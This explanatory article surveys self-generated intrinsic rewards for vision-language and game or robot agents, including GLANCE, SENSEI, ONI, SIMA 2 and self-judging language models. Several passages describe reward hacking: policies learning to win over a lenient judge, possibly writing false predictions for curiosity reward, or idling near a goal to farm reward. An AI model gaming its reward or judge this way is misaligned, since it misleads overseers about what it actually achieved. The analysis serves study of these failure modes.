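# Self-generated intrinsic rewards in vision-language agents, and how they drift from the intended goal

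## Rewards, exploration and models used as judges

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the result, and is adjusted so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. The reward usually comes from outside the program, for example from a game's score or an answer key. In some newer systems, a model produces the reward by rating its own behaviour or that of a closely related model. Designers then don't have to write a scoring rule for every task, but the reward can rise without the program doing what they wanted.

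The policy is the program being trained. It turns observations into actions or answers. In many recent agents, the policy is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and produces text. Software then turns that text into an action, such as a key press or a robot arm movement.

### Sparse rewards and exploration

Suppose a VLM agent in a survival game is told to light a campfire. At each step, the agent receives a picture of the screen and chooses an action. The game then moves to a new state and returns the next picture and a reward, which is usually zero. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over a whole attempt, with later rewards typically counting slightly less.

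The intended goal is what the designers want achieved, whether or not any reward measures it. In this case, it is a burning fire. The game's internal state records whether a fire is burning, and a reward based on that record is a verifiable reward because the check is outside the model. Answer keys provide this kind of check for mathematics, and unit tests (small programs that check other code) provide it for programming.

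Suppose the game gives a reward of 1 for a burning fire and 0 for everything else. The agent must gather wood and stone, open the right menu, place the campfire and light it before it gets any reward, and random key presses will almost never produce that sequence. Researchers call such a reward sparse. An attempt that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that makes no progress, so training can't reinforce the steps the agent got right.

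Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested a reward for surprising observations in VizDoom, a 3-D game in which their agent earned 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From the hardest starting room, the best route to the vest took about 350 steps. An agent with only the vest reward never reached it in three runs. An agent that also earned the reward for surprising observations achieved a perfect score in two of its three runs (66%).

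A reward for surprise is an intrinsic reward: the agent or its model computes it, and neither the task nor the environment supplies it. Designers commonly add it to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much the exploration bonus counts. The agent hardly explores if β is too small, and neglects the task to pursue the bonus if it is too large. The useful range depends on the system and the scale of both rewards. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for GLANCE, a curiosity-driven VLM agent. Some systems train only on the intrinsic reward, without a task reward, so nothing in training corrects the intrinsic reward if it diverges from the intended goal.

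### A short history

Curiosity rewards date from about 1990. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, restated an idea from his earlier work: reward the agent whenever its world model, a module that predicts the next observation, is wrong. As the predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent explores elsewhere. He recognized that in a random part of the environment the predictions never improve, so the agent keeps earning reward and stays there. He therefore rewarded improvement in the predictions instead of error, and in a small artificial world of 100 states the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Pathak and colleagues later applied the error-based version to images, where an agent could keep earning reward indefinitely by watching television static or leaves moving in a breeze. They considered improvement too hard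 to compute, so they measured error only on image features that help identify which action the agent took, which excludes leaves and static. Their agent still solved a moderately hard version of the vest task with noise covering 40% of the image, and it crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game.

Language models made a different kind of self-generated reward practical, because a model that can answer a question can also grade the answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B and a small set of human examples. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them from 0 to 5 against written criteria, and trained on pairs of its best- and worst-scoring answers. The new model then repeated the procedure. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4,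 rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, and its agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The experiments used only text, and the gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning. The answers also more than doubled in average length, and longer answers tend to receive higher marks. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method leads to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal.

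### Four sources of self-generated reward

Developers of language models have tried using a model's own verdicts, majority votes and confidence scores as rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) covers all three in its overview of earlier work. Agents that act in visual worlds add a fourth source of reward, surprise and interest.

When the reward is based on prediction error, the agent forecasts what it will observe next and receives a larger reward the further its forecast is from what it observes. In the campfire game, this rewards the agent for walking into an unexplored valley, but it may also reward staring at the rain, because rain is hard to predict.

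Judged interest is a reward based on a model's rating of how interesting a scene looks. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) built such a reward from a VLM's comparisons of images, reasoning that a novel sight may not be useful for any sensible task. VLMs learn from material that people produced, so their ratings probably favour things people would find worth handling, such as a desk drawer rather than the bare desktop.

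Confidence and agreement rewards are computed only from the model's own outputs, without an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for many variants. A confidence reward is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words, averaged over the whole answer. An agreement reward compares several answers to one question and gives 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. Both rewards are based on the assumption that a confident or popular answer is more likely to be correct. He and colleagues argue that such training produces sharpening, which means it concentrates the model on answers it already favoured, right or wrong. Their work concerns text. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers better than several minutes of play in a game.

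The remaining source is a model's judgment of whether an attempt succeeded. The model, called a judge, accepts the attempt, rejects it or gives it a score, and that output becomes the reward. A reference-free judge sees the task and the attempt but no correct answer or other ground truth.

Researchers use the word "intrinsic" differently. In the narrower sense, used by He and colleagues, it applies only to confidence and agreement, and a model's verification of its own answers counts as external. The broader sense covers all four sources, because a model computes the reward in each.

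### Which model is the judge

In self-rewarding training, the reward comes from the policy itself, a copy of it, or a closely related model. Which of these is used affects what can go wrong later.

If the judge shares the policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), every update to the policy also changes the judge. A frozen copy of the policy starts with the same knowledge and blind spots, but it stays fixed as training changes the policy. A separate model of the same family has its own weights and is often larger, though it probably shares some of the policy's tendencies. In *SIMA 2* (2025), for instance, a separate Gemini model scores videos of a game agent built from a smaller Gemini model.

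Some authors call a judge "frozen" when its weights are fixed only while it scores. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have a VLM describe an image and then answer a question from the description alone. They call the model frozen during this second step, but the next update changes it, so the judge shares the policy's weights. Their reward is also not reference-free, because the description earns credit only if the resulting answer matches the answer key.

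*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) tested how much the choice of judge matters by repeating one text-only training run with different judges. The same outside model graded every result. The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 7.22. It reached 13.64 as its own judge, 14.56 with an 8-billion-parameter judge of the same family and 17.89 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Self-judging therefore achieved about 60% of the gain from the largest judge, though the grader was itself a language model. *DRACO* (2026), which studied language-model agents on long tasks, compared a policy's judgements with those of the stronger model GPT-5.4 and found the policy good at only one of the judge's three jobs. That comparison measures agreement with GPT-5.4, which can also be mistaken.

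### True and false positives

In the campfire example, the agent makes 100 attempts, and 20 of them end with a burning fire. A VLM judge watches a video of each attempt and accepts or rejects it. An accepted success is a true positive, and an accepted failure is a false positive. A false positive could occur if the judge mistakes an orange sunset behind a pile of logs for flames.

Say the judge accepts 18 of the 20 successes and 24 of the 80 failures. Its true-positive rate is 90%, and its false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that it accepts, is 30%. It has accepted 42 attempts when only 20 succeeded. The difference of 22 percentage points is the judge-truth gap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks the gap down into two terms:

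judge-truth gap = (share of failures × false-positive rate) − (share of successes × share of successes rejected)

In this example, the gap is 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.22. A small gap does not prove that a judge is good, because rejected successes can cancel out accepted failures.

If the policy trains on these verdicts, each false positive earns the same reward as a real fire, so the policy piles up logs in front of the sunset more often. Suppose the false-positive rate rises to 90% while the number of fires stays at 20. The judge then accepts 90 out of 100 attempts, and the reward curve looks like that of an agent that has nearly mastered its task.

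### From scores to a changed policy

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is one of two training methods that recur in this field. The policy makes several attempts at one task, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. If the judge gives a reward of 1 to three campfire attempts out of eight and 0 to the rest, the average is 0.375, so each accepted attempt counts +0.625 and each rejected one −0.375. Many versions also divide these values by the spread of the group's rewards and add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

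Preference training needs only a ranking of two responses to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Yuan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which does this without a separate reward model.

Both methods learn from differences between attempts, so a judge that overrates every attempt by the same amount does less harm than you would expect from its judge-truth gap. But if the judge overrates a particular kind of failure, it steers the policy towards that failure.

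### Four ways the signal can go wrong

Drift is a gap between the rewarded behaviour and the intended goal that grows during training. It can begin in the judge or in the choice of what the agent practises. The reward signal can also run out.

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge, because the judge's mistakes stay in place long enough for the policy to find them. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, then showed the answers to an unchanged copy of the original judge. The copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after it, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Exploitation is not inevitable, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also worked only with text, but its judge's stated probabilities had been matched beforehand to how often answers were correct. Over 25,600 training samples, the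 judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

One response is to keep training the judge. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues for this because a policy's answers become closer in quality as it improves, and a judge trained on earlier answers may no longer tell them apart. But a judge that changes can also get worse. *Co-RL* (2026) reports that when a language model trained on its own majority votes, training reinforced wrong majority answers and the votes became less accurate. The risk is clearest when the judge and the policy share the same trainable weights. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) warns that the training reward can then rise with no improvement on unseen problems. *J-Zero* (2026), however, retrained a judge alongside the models that set and solved its text tasks, and the judge's accuracy on a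 standard test rose slightly, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Changing the judge therefore doesn't always make it worse, though a standard test may miss the particular errors that a policy has learned to exploit.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes cannot help if the agent practises the wrong tasks. An agent that chooses tasks it can already achieve might spend thousands of attempts picking up sticks and opening menus, and succeed at them without ever making a fire. He et al. describe systems in which a task-setting model receives the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident in its answer. This favours tasks of suitable difficulty, but those tasks can still be useless. Rewarding what a judge finds interesting carries a similar risk, since the most interesting sight in the game may be a ruined tower far from any firewood.

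Finally, the reward signal can fade to nothing. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent by curiosity on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, then continued its training on the third. The agent could not get past a difficult stretch, and everything before it had become predictable. With almost no reward left, the policy decayed, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 97.5. In GLANCE, Li and colleagues call the early disappearance of the reward "curiosity drain". A similar problem occurs in GRPO, where a group of attempts with equal rewards produces no update. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 57% of the training groups had all eight answers right or all eight wrong, so even a perfect judge of correctness would have scored the answers within each of those groups equally. This can also happen after a policy has learned to exploit its judge. If all eight campfire attempts pass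 because each shows a sunset behind the logs, their rewards are equal and GRPO does not change the policy.

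## Agents rewarded for surprise, interest or confidence

Early curiosity agents used a separate module to predict the next observation, whereas in GLANCE the policy makes the prediction in words. Li and colleagues chose this design because recent VLM agents often write down their predictions before they act, and a separate visual predictor would not affect that reasoning. They built GLANCE on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open-weight VLM with about 3 billion parameters.

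### How GLANCE rewards a wrong prediction

At each turn, the agent receives an image and writes a description of the scene, its reasoning, a prediction of the next scene and one or more actions. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the agent might predict that the player will end up above the box.

To compare this sentence with a picture, GLANCE takes the language model's internal activity at the end of the prediction, a vector of 2,048 numbers. A small two-layer network called the projector maps that vector into the space that the VLM's vision encoder uses to represent images. Once the agent has acted, a second vision encoder, the target encoder, turns the new image into a vector of the same kind. The error is the squared distance between the two vectors after each has been scaled to length 1:

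error = ‖ p/‖p‖ − q/‖q‖ ‖²

Here p is the projected prediction and q represents the image the agent sees next. The error depends only on the directions of these vectors and equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The intrinsic reward is β times this error, after the error is rescaled to keep its typical size steady during training.

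The target encoder starts as a copy of the policy's vision encoder and follows it slowly:

new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × policy encoder weights

With α close to 1, the target barely changes between updates. When Li and colleagues replaced the target with a direct copy of the policy's current encoder, training became unstable.

Each round of training has two stages. The first reduces the prediction error by adjusting the projector and the policy's vision encoder, while the language model stays frozen. The second updates the whole VLM, including the language model, to increase the total reward, which trains the policy to seek out prediction error. This stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates future reward with an extra network, the value function, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

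### Results with a task reward

Li and colleagues tested GLANCE on two grid puzzles (Sokoban and FrozenLake), navigation in simulated rooms, a simulated robot arm, and a task in which the agent writes code to reproduce a drawing. They added it to VAGEN, an existing training method for VLM agents. With a sparse task reward and a small reward for correct formatting, this raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.80. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, where success rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The other four tasks improved by 0.02 or 0.03 each. The untrained model scored 0.21 overall, so most of the improvement over it came from ordinary training on the task reward.

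The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the results have no error bars. The robot-arm score for each skill is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests about eight test attempts per skill. If so, the overall robot-arm improvement from 0.91 to 0.94 amounts to one more opened drawer. Curiosity had a larger effect with a cruder version of PPO that gives every word in a turn the same credit. It raised robot-arm success from 0.25 to 0.66, although navigation fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79.

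Li and colleagues also write that GLANCE learns effective exploration without any external reward, but they report no run without one. The closest experiment uses a version of VAGEN that has both a task reward and a reward from a language-model judge, which checks the agent's descriptions and predictions against the game's true state. Removing only the judge's reward lowered VAGEN's Sokoban success from 0.79 to 0.63. Adding GLANCE then raised it to 0.67, so curiosity recovered about a quarter of the loss.

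### Curiosity drain

Curiosity drain, the early loss of the reward, begins in the projector, a small network that learns quickly. The projector finds a superficial match between predictions and images before the vision encoder has adapted to the task. The prediction error then falls towards zero, and the agent stops exploring while much of the environment is still unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues address this by resetting the projector. If the error changes by less than 0.1 per step for 30 consecutive steps in the grid puzzles, or 20 in the other tasks, the program replaces the projector's weights with random ones but keeps the vision encoder, which has by then learned to represent more detail. Without resets, the agent learned reasonably well at first but fell behind later in training.

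*GLANCE*, a conference poster by Li, Hou and colleagues on the same method, plots the error and the success rate over one training run. The error jumps at each reset, and success rises afterwards. Success usually rises during training anyway, so the comparison with an agent that had no resets is better evidence that resets help.

A reset also makes the reward a poor measure of which scenes are new until the projector has relearned the common ones. A random projector's output points in a direction unrelated to the next image, and two unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles. The error should therefore be close to 2 for every scene, including those the agent described correctly. This makes familiar scenes worth visiting again, as Li and colleagues intended.

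### Can the agent profit from bad predictions?

The policy writes the prediction and receives a higher reward when the prediction is wrong. It could, in principle, stand in front of a wall and predict that it will be in the kitchen. Freezing the language model does not prevent this, because it is frozen only while training reduces the prediction error. PPO later updates the model and reinforces whatever text preceded a high reward, including false predictions.

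The projector provides some protection against rewarding false predictions. If the agent always predicts "left" when the box moves right, the projector can learn to translate "left" into an image of the box on the right, and the false prediction stops earning a reward. The vector at the end of the prediction also carries information about the current image and the earlier text, so the projector may predict the next scene correctly even when the sentence is false. A low error therefore does not prove that the agent wrote something true.

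The version of GLANCE with a language-model judge has a more direct safeguard, because the judge rewards correct predictions. The sparse-reward version lacks this safeguard. The only other safeguard is the task reward, which is 10 for success in the puzzles.

Li and colleagues wanted to test whether curiosity ties the agent's reasoning more closely to what it sees, but they measured success rates, not the accuracy of the written predictions. They could have used their judge to check the predictions during sparse-reward training without including the results in the reward. False predictions are unlikely to have done serious damage in Sokoban, given the higher score, but the agent could still have learned to write some.

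### The noisy TV problem

The agent may also seek out scenes that nobody could predict, such as television static. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. It arises because prediction error reflects both what the agent has not yet learned and chance, which more experience cannot remove. Li and colleagues treat their prediction error as a stand-in for what the agent has not yet learned, but their formula does not separate this from chance.

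Parts of the design may limit the problem. The error compares encoded features instead of pixels, and the encoder may gradually discard details that the agent's predictions never help forecast. The weight β also keeps the bonus small relative to the task reward. Performance dropped at β = 0.5, which Li and colleagues attribute to noisy exploration.

However, none of the experiments by Li and colleagues includes a source of endless surprise. FrozenLake would have offered a simple test, because the standard game can make the player slip sideways at random. They switched slipping off, although they still warned the agent that the tiles were slippery. Attempts also lasted at most three turns in the puzzles and four in navigation, which left the agent little time to linger anywhere.

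### Rewarding what a VLM finds interesting

SENSEI uses GPT-4 as the VLM that judges interest. Before the main exploration began, Sancaktar and colleagues showed it pairs of images from the environment and asked which was more interesting. GPT-4 never controlled the agent; the policy was a separate, much smaller network, so training could not change GPT-4.

Plan2Explore, an existing curiosity method, first explored the environment and collected images. GPT-4 compared 100,000 pairs of these images for each of two video-game tasks and 200,000 pairs for a robot simulation. A small image network then learned to give higher scores to the images GPT-4 preferred. During exploration, this network scored each new image.

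The agent also trains a world model that predicts what will happen next and how interesting it will be. With this model, the agent can simulate a sequence of actions and estimate how interesting it would be without querying GPT-4 or carrying it out.

The agent's reward adds interest to a measure of uncertainty:

exploration reward = a × interest + b × disagreement

Disagreement is the variance among the forecasts of eight small models that predict the world model's next state. It is a better guide than raw prediction error to what the agent can still learn. After training on enough static, all eight models should converge on the same average forecast, so their disagreement fades even though each forecast remains wrong.

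The weights a and b depend on the situation. In one game, the agent mainly pursues interest (a = 1, b = 0.1) until its current state's interest score is in the top 10% of recent scores. Then it mainly pursues uncertainty (a = 0.3, b = 1). For example, the agent might walk to a key because keys have high interest scores, then try new actions there, such as picking it up.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI in MiniHack, a dungeon game, and in Robodesk, a simulation of a robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball and a drawer. The agents received no task reward while exploring. In both MiniHack tasks, averaged over ten runs, SENSEI handled keys, doors and chests and completed the tasks more often than Plan2Explore did. In Robodesk, over three runs of a million steps, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm, while SENSEI interacted with most objects more than Plan2Explore or random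 network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar images.

When a new agent trained on the MiniHack tasks with a task reward, it learned faster with the world model SENSEI had learned during exploration than with Plan2Explore's or with none. In the task with a locked door, PPO without a world model needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently, while SENSEI learned its world model from 500,000 steps of exploration.

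### An agent that would not open the chest

One agent was given only the interest reward. In one MiniHack task, the agent must find a key, carry it to a chest and open the chest, which ends the attempt. GPT-4 rated standing next to the chest with the key as interesting, and the agent often reached that point and stayed there. It could keep collecting reward for the rest of an attempt of up to 800 steps, whereas opening the chest would have stopped the reward.

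GPT-4's judgment was reasonable, because a player with the key beside the chest is close to success. The problem came from rewarding that situation at every step. A constant reward for standing near the goal isn't one of the forms of reward shaping proven to leave a task's best policy unchanged. Adding the disagreement reward helped because hovering becomes predictable, while the effect of opening the chest remains uncertain. SENSEI, which had both rewards, collected substantially more task rewards.

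The balance between the rewards also mattered in Robodesk. When Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the switching rule with fixed weights and gave the interest reward a large weight, the agent ended up handling mostly the drawer, the buttons and one block. With the switching rule, all four settings they tried performed at least as well as Plan2Explore.

Other problems came from the images. GPT-4 sometimes mistook the staircase at the entrance of the dungeon for the exit, so Sancaktar and colleagues redrew the entrance as plain floor. In Robodesk, the robot's arm could hide objects from the camera, so the researchers had GPT-4 judge each pair from two angles and kept only the pairs on which its two verdicts agreed, about 70%. When hand-written rules replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the agent interacted with objects more often, so errors in the VLM's verdicts probably limited SENSEI's performance.

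Human-written instructions also partly defined what the VLM should treat as interesting. The Robodesk instructions listed holding an object, pushing a button or opening the drawer as interesting, and a retracted arm as uninteresting. In another version, GPT-4 was given a picture of the desk and wrote its own description of what would be worth exploring. That agent handled the objects about as often as the first, which suggests that GPT-4 could generate much of this guidance itself, at least in a scene whose purpose is easy to guess.

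### Learning the reward during training

SENSEI needs a varied set of images before it can learn what is interesting, and an agent that explores badly may never collect one. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) describes ONI, a system that doesn't need such a set in advance. A language model labels the agent's experience while the agent is still learning, and the reward model and the policy improve together.

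ONI's judge reads text, not images. ONI was tested on NetHack, the large dungeon game on which MiniHack is based, where short messages describe events such as finding a hidden passage or killing a monster. The judge, a fixed copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, labelled these messages on a separate machine. The agent played far too fast for the judge to read everything, so over 2 billion steps the judge labelled only about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent observed.

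Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the labels into a reward. The simplest stores each message with its label, "helpful" or "unhelpful", and pays 1 when a helpful message appears again. Another trains a classifier on the labels so that it can also score new messages. The last asks the language model which of two messages is better and fits a score r to its choices:

probability that A is preferred to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

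They tested each version over five runs on maximizing the game's score and on three tasks with sparse rewards: finding a character called the Oracle and reaching the staircases on the third and fourth levels. Agents with only the task reward failed completely on the sparse tasks, while all three versions of ONI made clear progress. The classifier matched an earlier system, Motif, on every task except finding the Oracle. Motif had an advantage because it learned its reward from the experience of an agent already trained for a billion steps on the game's score.

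The classifier also worked better with few labels. When Zheng and colleagues discarded 99% of the labels, the classifier's performance on the Oracle task hardly changed, while the version that stored messages got much worse. Learning a score from comparisons brought no clear benefit, possibly because the tasks cover only the early part of the game, where the same messages recur.

In further runs, the agents received no task reward at all. Those with the classifier beat Motif on three of the four measures of progress, which were gold collected, character level, depth reached and area explored. Zheng and colleagues gave the language model opposite instructions, to collect gold without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold. The resulting agents behaved differently, in line with the instructions. A baseline that only compared the words in the goal with those in the game's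 messages produced almost the same behaviour for both goals, presumably because the two goals use nearly the same words.

### Rewarding confidence in an action

The systems above all push the agent towards something new or interesting. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, instead reward a simulated household robot for being sure of what to do. Their robot chooses among 20 actions, such as moving forward or picking up an object, and its policy gives each one a probability. The reward, which they call self-certainty, measures how unevenly the policy spreads these probabilities:

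self-certainty = −(1/N) × Σ log(N × probability of action i)

N is the number of actions, and the sum runs over all of them. A policy that assigns equal probability to all 20 actions scores 0. If it assigns 90% to one action and divides the rest equally among the others, it scores about 2.0, and at 99% it scores about 4.2. The score has no upper limit because it keeps growing as the other probabilities approach zero.

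The confidence measure comes from work on language-model reasoning, where confident answers are more often correct. Yong and colleagues argue that a robot policy with extensive prior training should likewise be more confident when a task is going as expected. Their policy had already been trained on demonstrations, so its confidence had some basis from the start.

A VLM also scores the robot's progress, but only briefly. A language model first divides the task into subgoals, using a list of the rooms and objects in the whole house. The VLM, Amazon's Nova Pro, then looks at consecutive camera images and estimates how much of the task is complete. The robot earns reward only when this estimate exceeds its previous best:

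progress reward = new best estimate − previous best estimate

A single wrong estimate could therefore prevent real progress from being rewarded later. If Nova Pro wrongly recognized the target and estimated 90% completion, further progress would earn no reward until the estimate passed 90%. To prevent this, the program compares each estimate with its neighbours and removes isolated spikes.

Progress scores serve only to prepare the value function during the first 200,000 steps, which is at most 1% of training. Yong and colleagues did this to avoid the cost of querying the VLM at every step, but it also gives the policy little opportunity to exploit Nova Pro's mistakes. For the remaining 20 to 50 million steps, the reward is:

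total reward = 10 × task success + 0.1 × self-certainty

On CHORES, a set of household tasks in simulated homes, the method outperformed FLaRe, which trains the same kind of policy with the task reward alone. Success at finding and picking up an object rose from 65.2% to 70.7%, and the policy had started from 14.0% before any reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested each addition separately:

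| Success rate (%) | Task reward only | With self-certainty | With VLM progress | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Find an object | 85.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Find an object with a given use | 79.7 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 90.1 |

Each addition produced most of the gain on its own. On the last task, which the policy's original training did not include, self-certainty alone added 10 of the 10.4 points.

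The large weight on success does not by itself keep the robot focused on the task, because the robot receives the success reward once but the confidence reward at every step. At 99% confidence, the confidence reward is about 0.42 per step, so unless the two rewards are rescaled, about 24 steps of confident wandering would bring as much reward as finishing the task. The robots did not behave this way, and with self-certainty they finished their tasks more efficiently than with the task reward alone. But Yong and colleagues found that too large a weight on confidence made training unstable, and the policy lost skills it already had.

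### Opposite ways to fail

A reward for surprise shrinks as the agent learns, while a reward for confidence grows. A curiosity-driven agent therefore tends to fail because its reward fades or because it gets stuck on something that never becomes predictable, such as the rain in the campfire game.

A confidence reward grows with training. When training makes a favoured action more likely, the policy's self-certainty rises, even if it has learned nothing about the world. The higher reward then reinforces the same action. An agent trained this way might pick up sticks forever because it always knows how to pick up the next one, though it has no reason to watch something unpredictable like rain. If its favoured action is wrong, its confidence makes it less likely to try the alternative that would reveal the mistake.

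The task reward can correct either tendency, but overconfidence is harder to correct. A curious agent keeps reaching new situations, one of which may contain the first success, while an overconfident agent may stop making the varied attempts it needs to learn from the task reward. Rewarding confidence is therefore safer for a policy that already succeeds fairly often, like the pretrained household robot, than for one that has yet to succeed.

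GLANCE measures uncertainty about the next scene, while self-certainty measures confidence in the next action. A robot can be sure that it should open a door without knowing what is behind it. An agent could therefore earn both rewards at once, and combining them would not simply cancel them out.

### What a higher success rate can show

All four systems were evaluated at least partly on outcomes recorded by the environment, such as whether the box reached its target or the robot picked up the right object. Gains on these measures can't come merely from a judge scoring more leniently. However, GLANCE and the household robot also received a task reward based on the same kind of check throughout training. Their results support using surprise or confidence to supplement a verifiable reward, but don't show what the agents would have done without one.

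SENSEI and ONI come closer to that situation because some of their agents explored without a task reward, but people still decided what counted as good exploration. In Robodesk, GPT-4's instructions described handling objects as interesting, and the main measure of success was how often the robot handled objects. Success on that measure shows that the agent absorbed the preference, which is useful if the designers want a robot that handles objects. It is weaker evidence about whether a VLM's sense of interest would lead to a goal that nobody had described. The MiniHack results are stronger evidence on this point because the game itself recorded whether the agent escaped or opened the chest.

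Agents can pass even a check outside the model without achieving the intended goal. Zheng and colleagues kept NetHack's Oracle task because it is still hard, though they note that agents in earlier work had found unexpected ways to collect its reward. A higher success rate on this task means that more agents triggered the game's check, but someone would have to watch them play to know how many had found the Oracle.

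## Agents that set their own tasks and score their own attempts

In the systems above, people chose the tasks or left the agent to explore without any. Some newer agents also receive their tasks from a model. A task setter proposes a task, the agent attempts it, a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The retrained agent then gets new tasks. Once this loop is running, nobody has to write tasks, demonstrate solutions or mark results.

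### The SIMA 2 loop

SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, takes the same screen images a human player sees as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements. Its policy is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The developers first trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. So it could already walk, use menus and follow instructions when the developers put it into a game it had never trained on. The paper *SIMA 2* describes how the agent kept learning in that game from its own attempts.

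The task setter is a Gemini model instructed to propose tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current position. It can change the task while the agent plays. It can also use earlier scores to choose tasks that exercise the agent's weakest skills.

Another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. This judge is reference-free, since it has no access to the game's internal state. The agent trains on its scored attempts and then makes new ones.

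To calibrate the rubric, the developers had people watch pairs of attempts at a task and choose the more successful one, then adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores matched such choices on a small dataset. This tests whether the judge ranks attempts as people do, but not whether 50 is the right threshold for success. If one campfire attempt ends with a pile of wood and another with an unlit campfire, a judge that scores them 55 and 70 has ranked them correctly but counted both failures as successes. *SIMA 2* gives no false-positive rate for the judge.

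### Results in ASKA and Genie 3

The main test took place in ASKA, a Viking survival game. To study learning separately from the choice of tasks, the developers began with a fixed set, such as picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter and opening a workshop's menu. At first the agent scored 50 or more on under a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds of training it did so on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. The skills it learned included finding a rain collector and extinguishing a campfire.

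The developers then switched on the task setter and told it to focus on skills that advance the game, such as gathering, crafting and building. The agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in its training games. The task setter used the judge's scores to find such weaknesses and gave the agent more crafting practice, after which it learned to use the menu.

Afterwards, people gave the trained agent instructions one at a time to test how far it could get through the game's technology tree, the sequence of items and buildings a player must make to progress. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within the one-hour limit.

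The developers also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic scenes that an agent can move around in. They trained the agent in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out ones.

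### How independent the checks were

In ASKA, the judge that trained the agent also produced all the scores on the fixed tasks. A higher score could therefore mean that the agent played better or that it had learned to do what the judge overrates. Training raised the reward, even on tasks where the agent began with low scores, but the results don't show how far the judge's scores were from the agent's actual performance.

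Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the rubric penalizes unnecessary actions. An agent that walks straight to the berries could outscore a player who looks around first, even if both gather them, so a higher average score does not necessarily mean more successes.

For the fixed tasks, *SIMA 2* reports only the judge's scores, although a better check was available. The developers compared the original SIMA 2 with its predecessor in ASKA using programs that read on-screen text to detect whether a task was complete. They could have run the same programs on the agent before and after self-training to see whether real successes rose along with the scores.

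Progress through the technology tree is stronger evidence because a person gave the instructions and the game's rules, not the judge's score, determined whether the agent got a shelter. An agent that had only learned to look successful would have stalled at the first item it could not make. The result supports the claim that self-training taught SIMA 2 useful skills in a new game. It provides little information about how often the judge was wrong, and it does not test whether the agent could progress without a person choosing each step.

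The held-out Genie 3 scenes test whether learning carries over to new places, but the same judge scored those attempts. If it accepts an agent that stops well short of its target, it may make this mistake as readily in a forest as in a street. Its verdicts are also harder to check than they would be in an ordinary simulator. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a physics simulator has an explicit state, whereas the state of a learned world model is implicit. Genie 3 is a learned world model, so no program can look up the target's position, and people would have to watch the videos to check the verdicts.

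### SEAgent

Office software is easier to check, because a program can inspect the finished document or the changed setting. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such checks to test both the judge and the agent in a similar loop for computer use. The agent is UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter VLM that looks at screenshots and responds with clicks and typing. The task setter is a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the judge is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter VLM called the World State Model.

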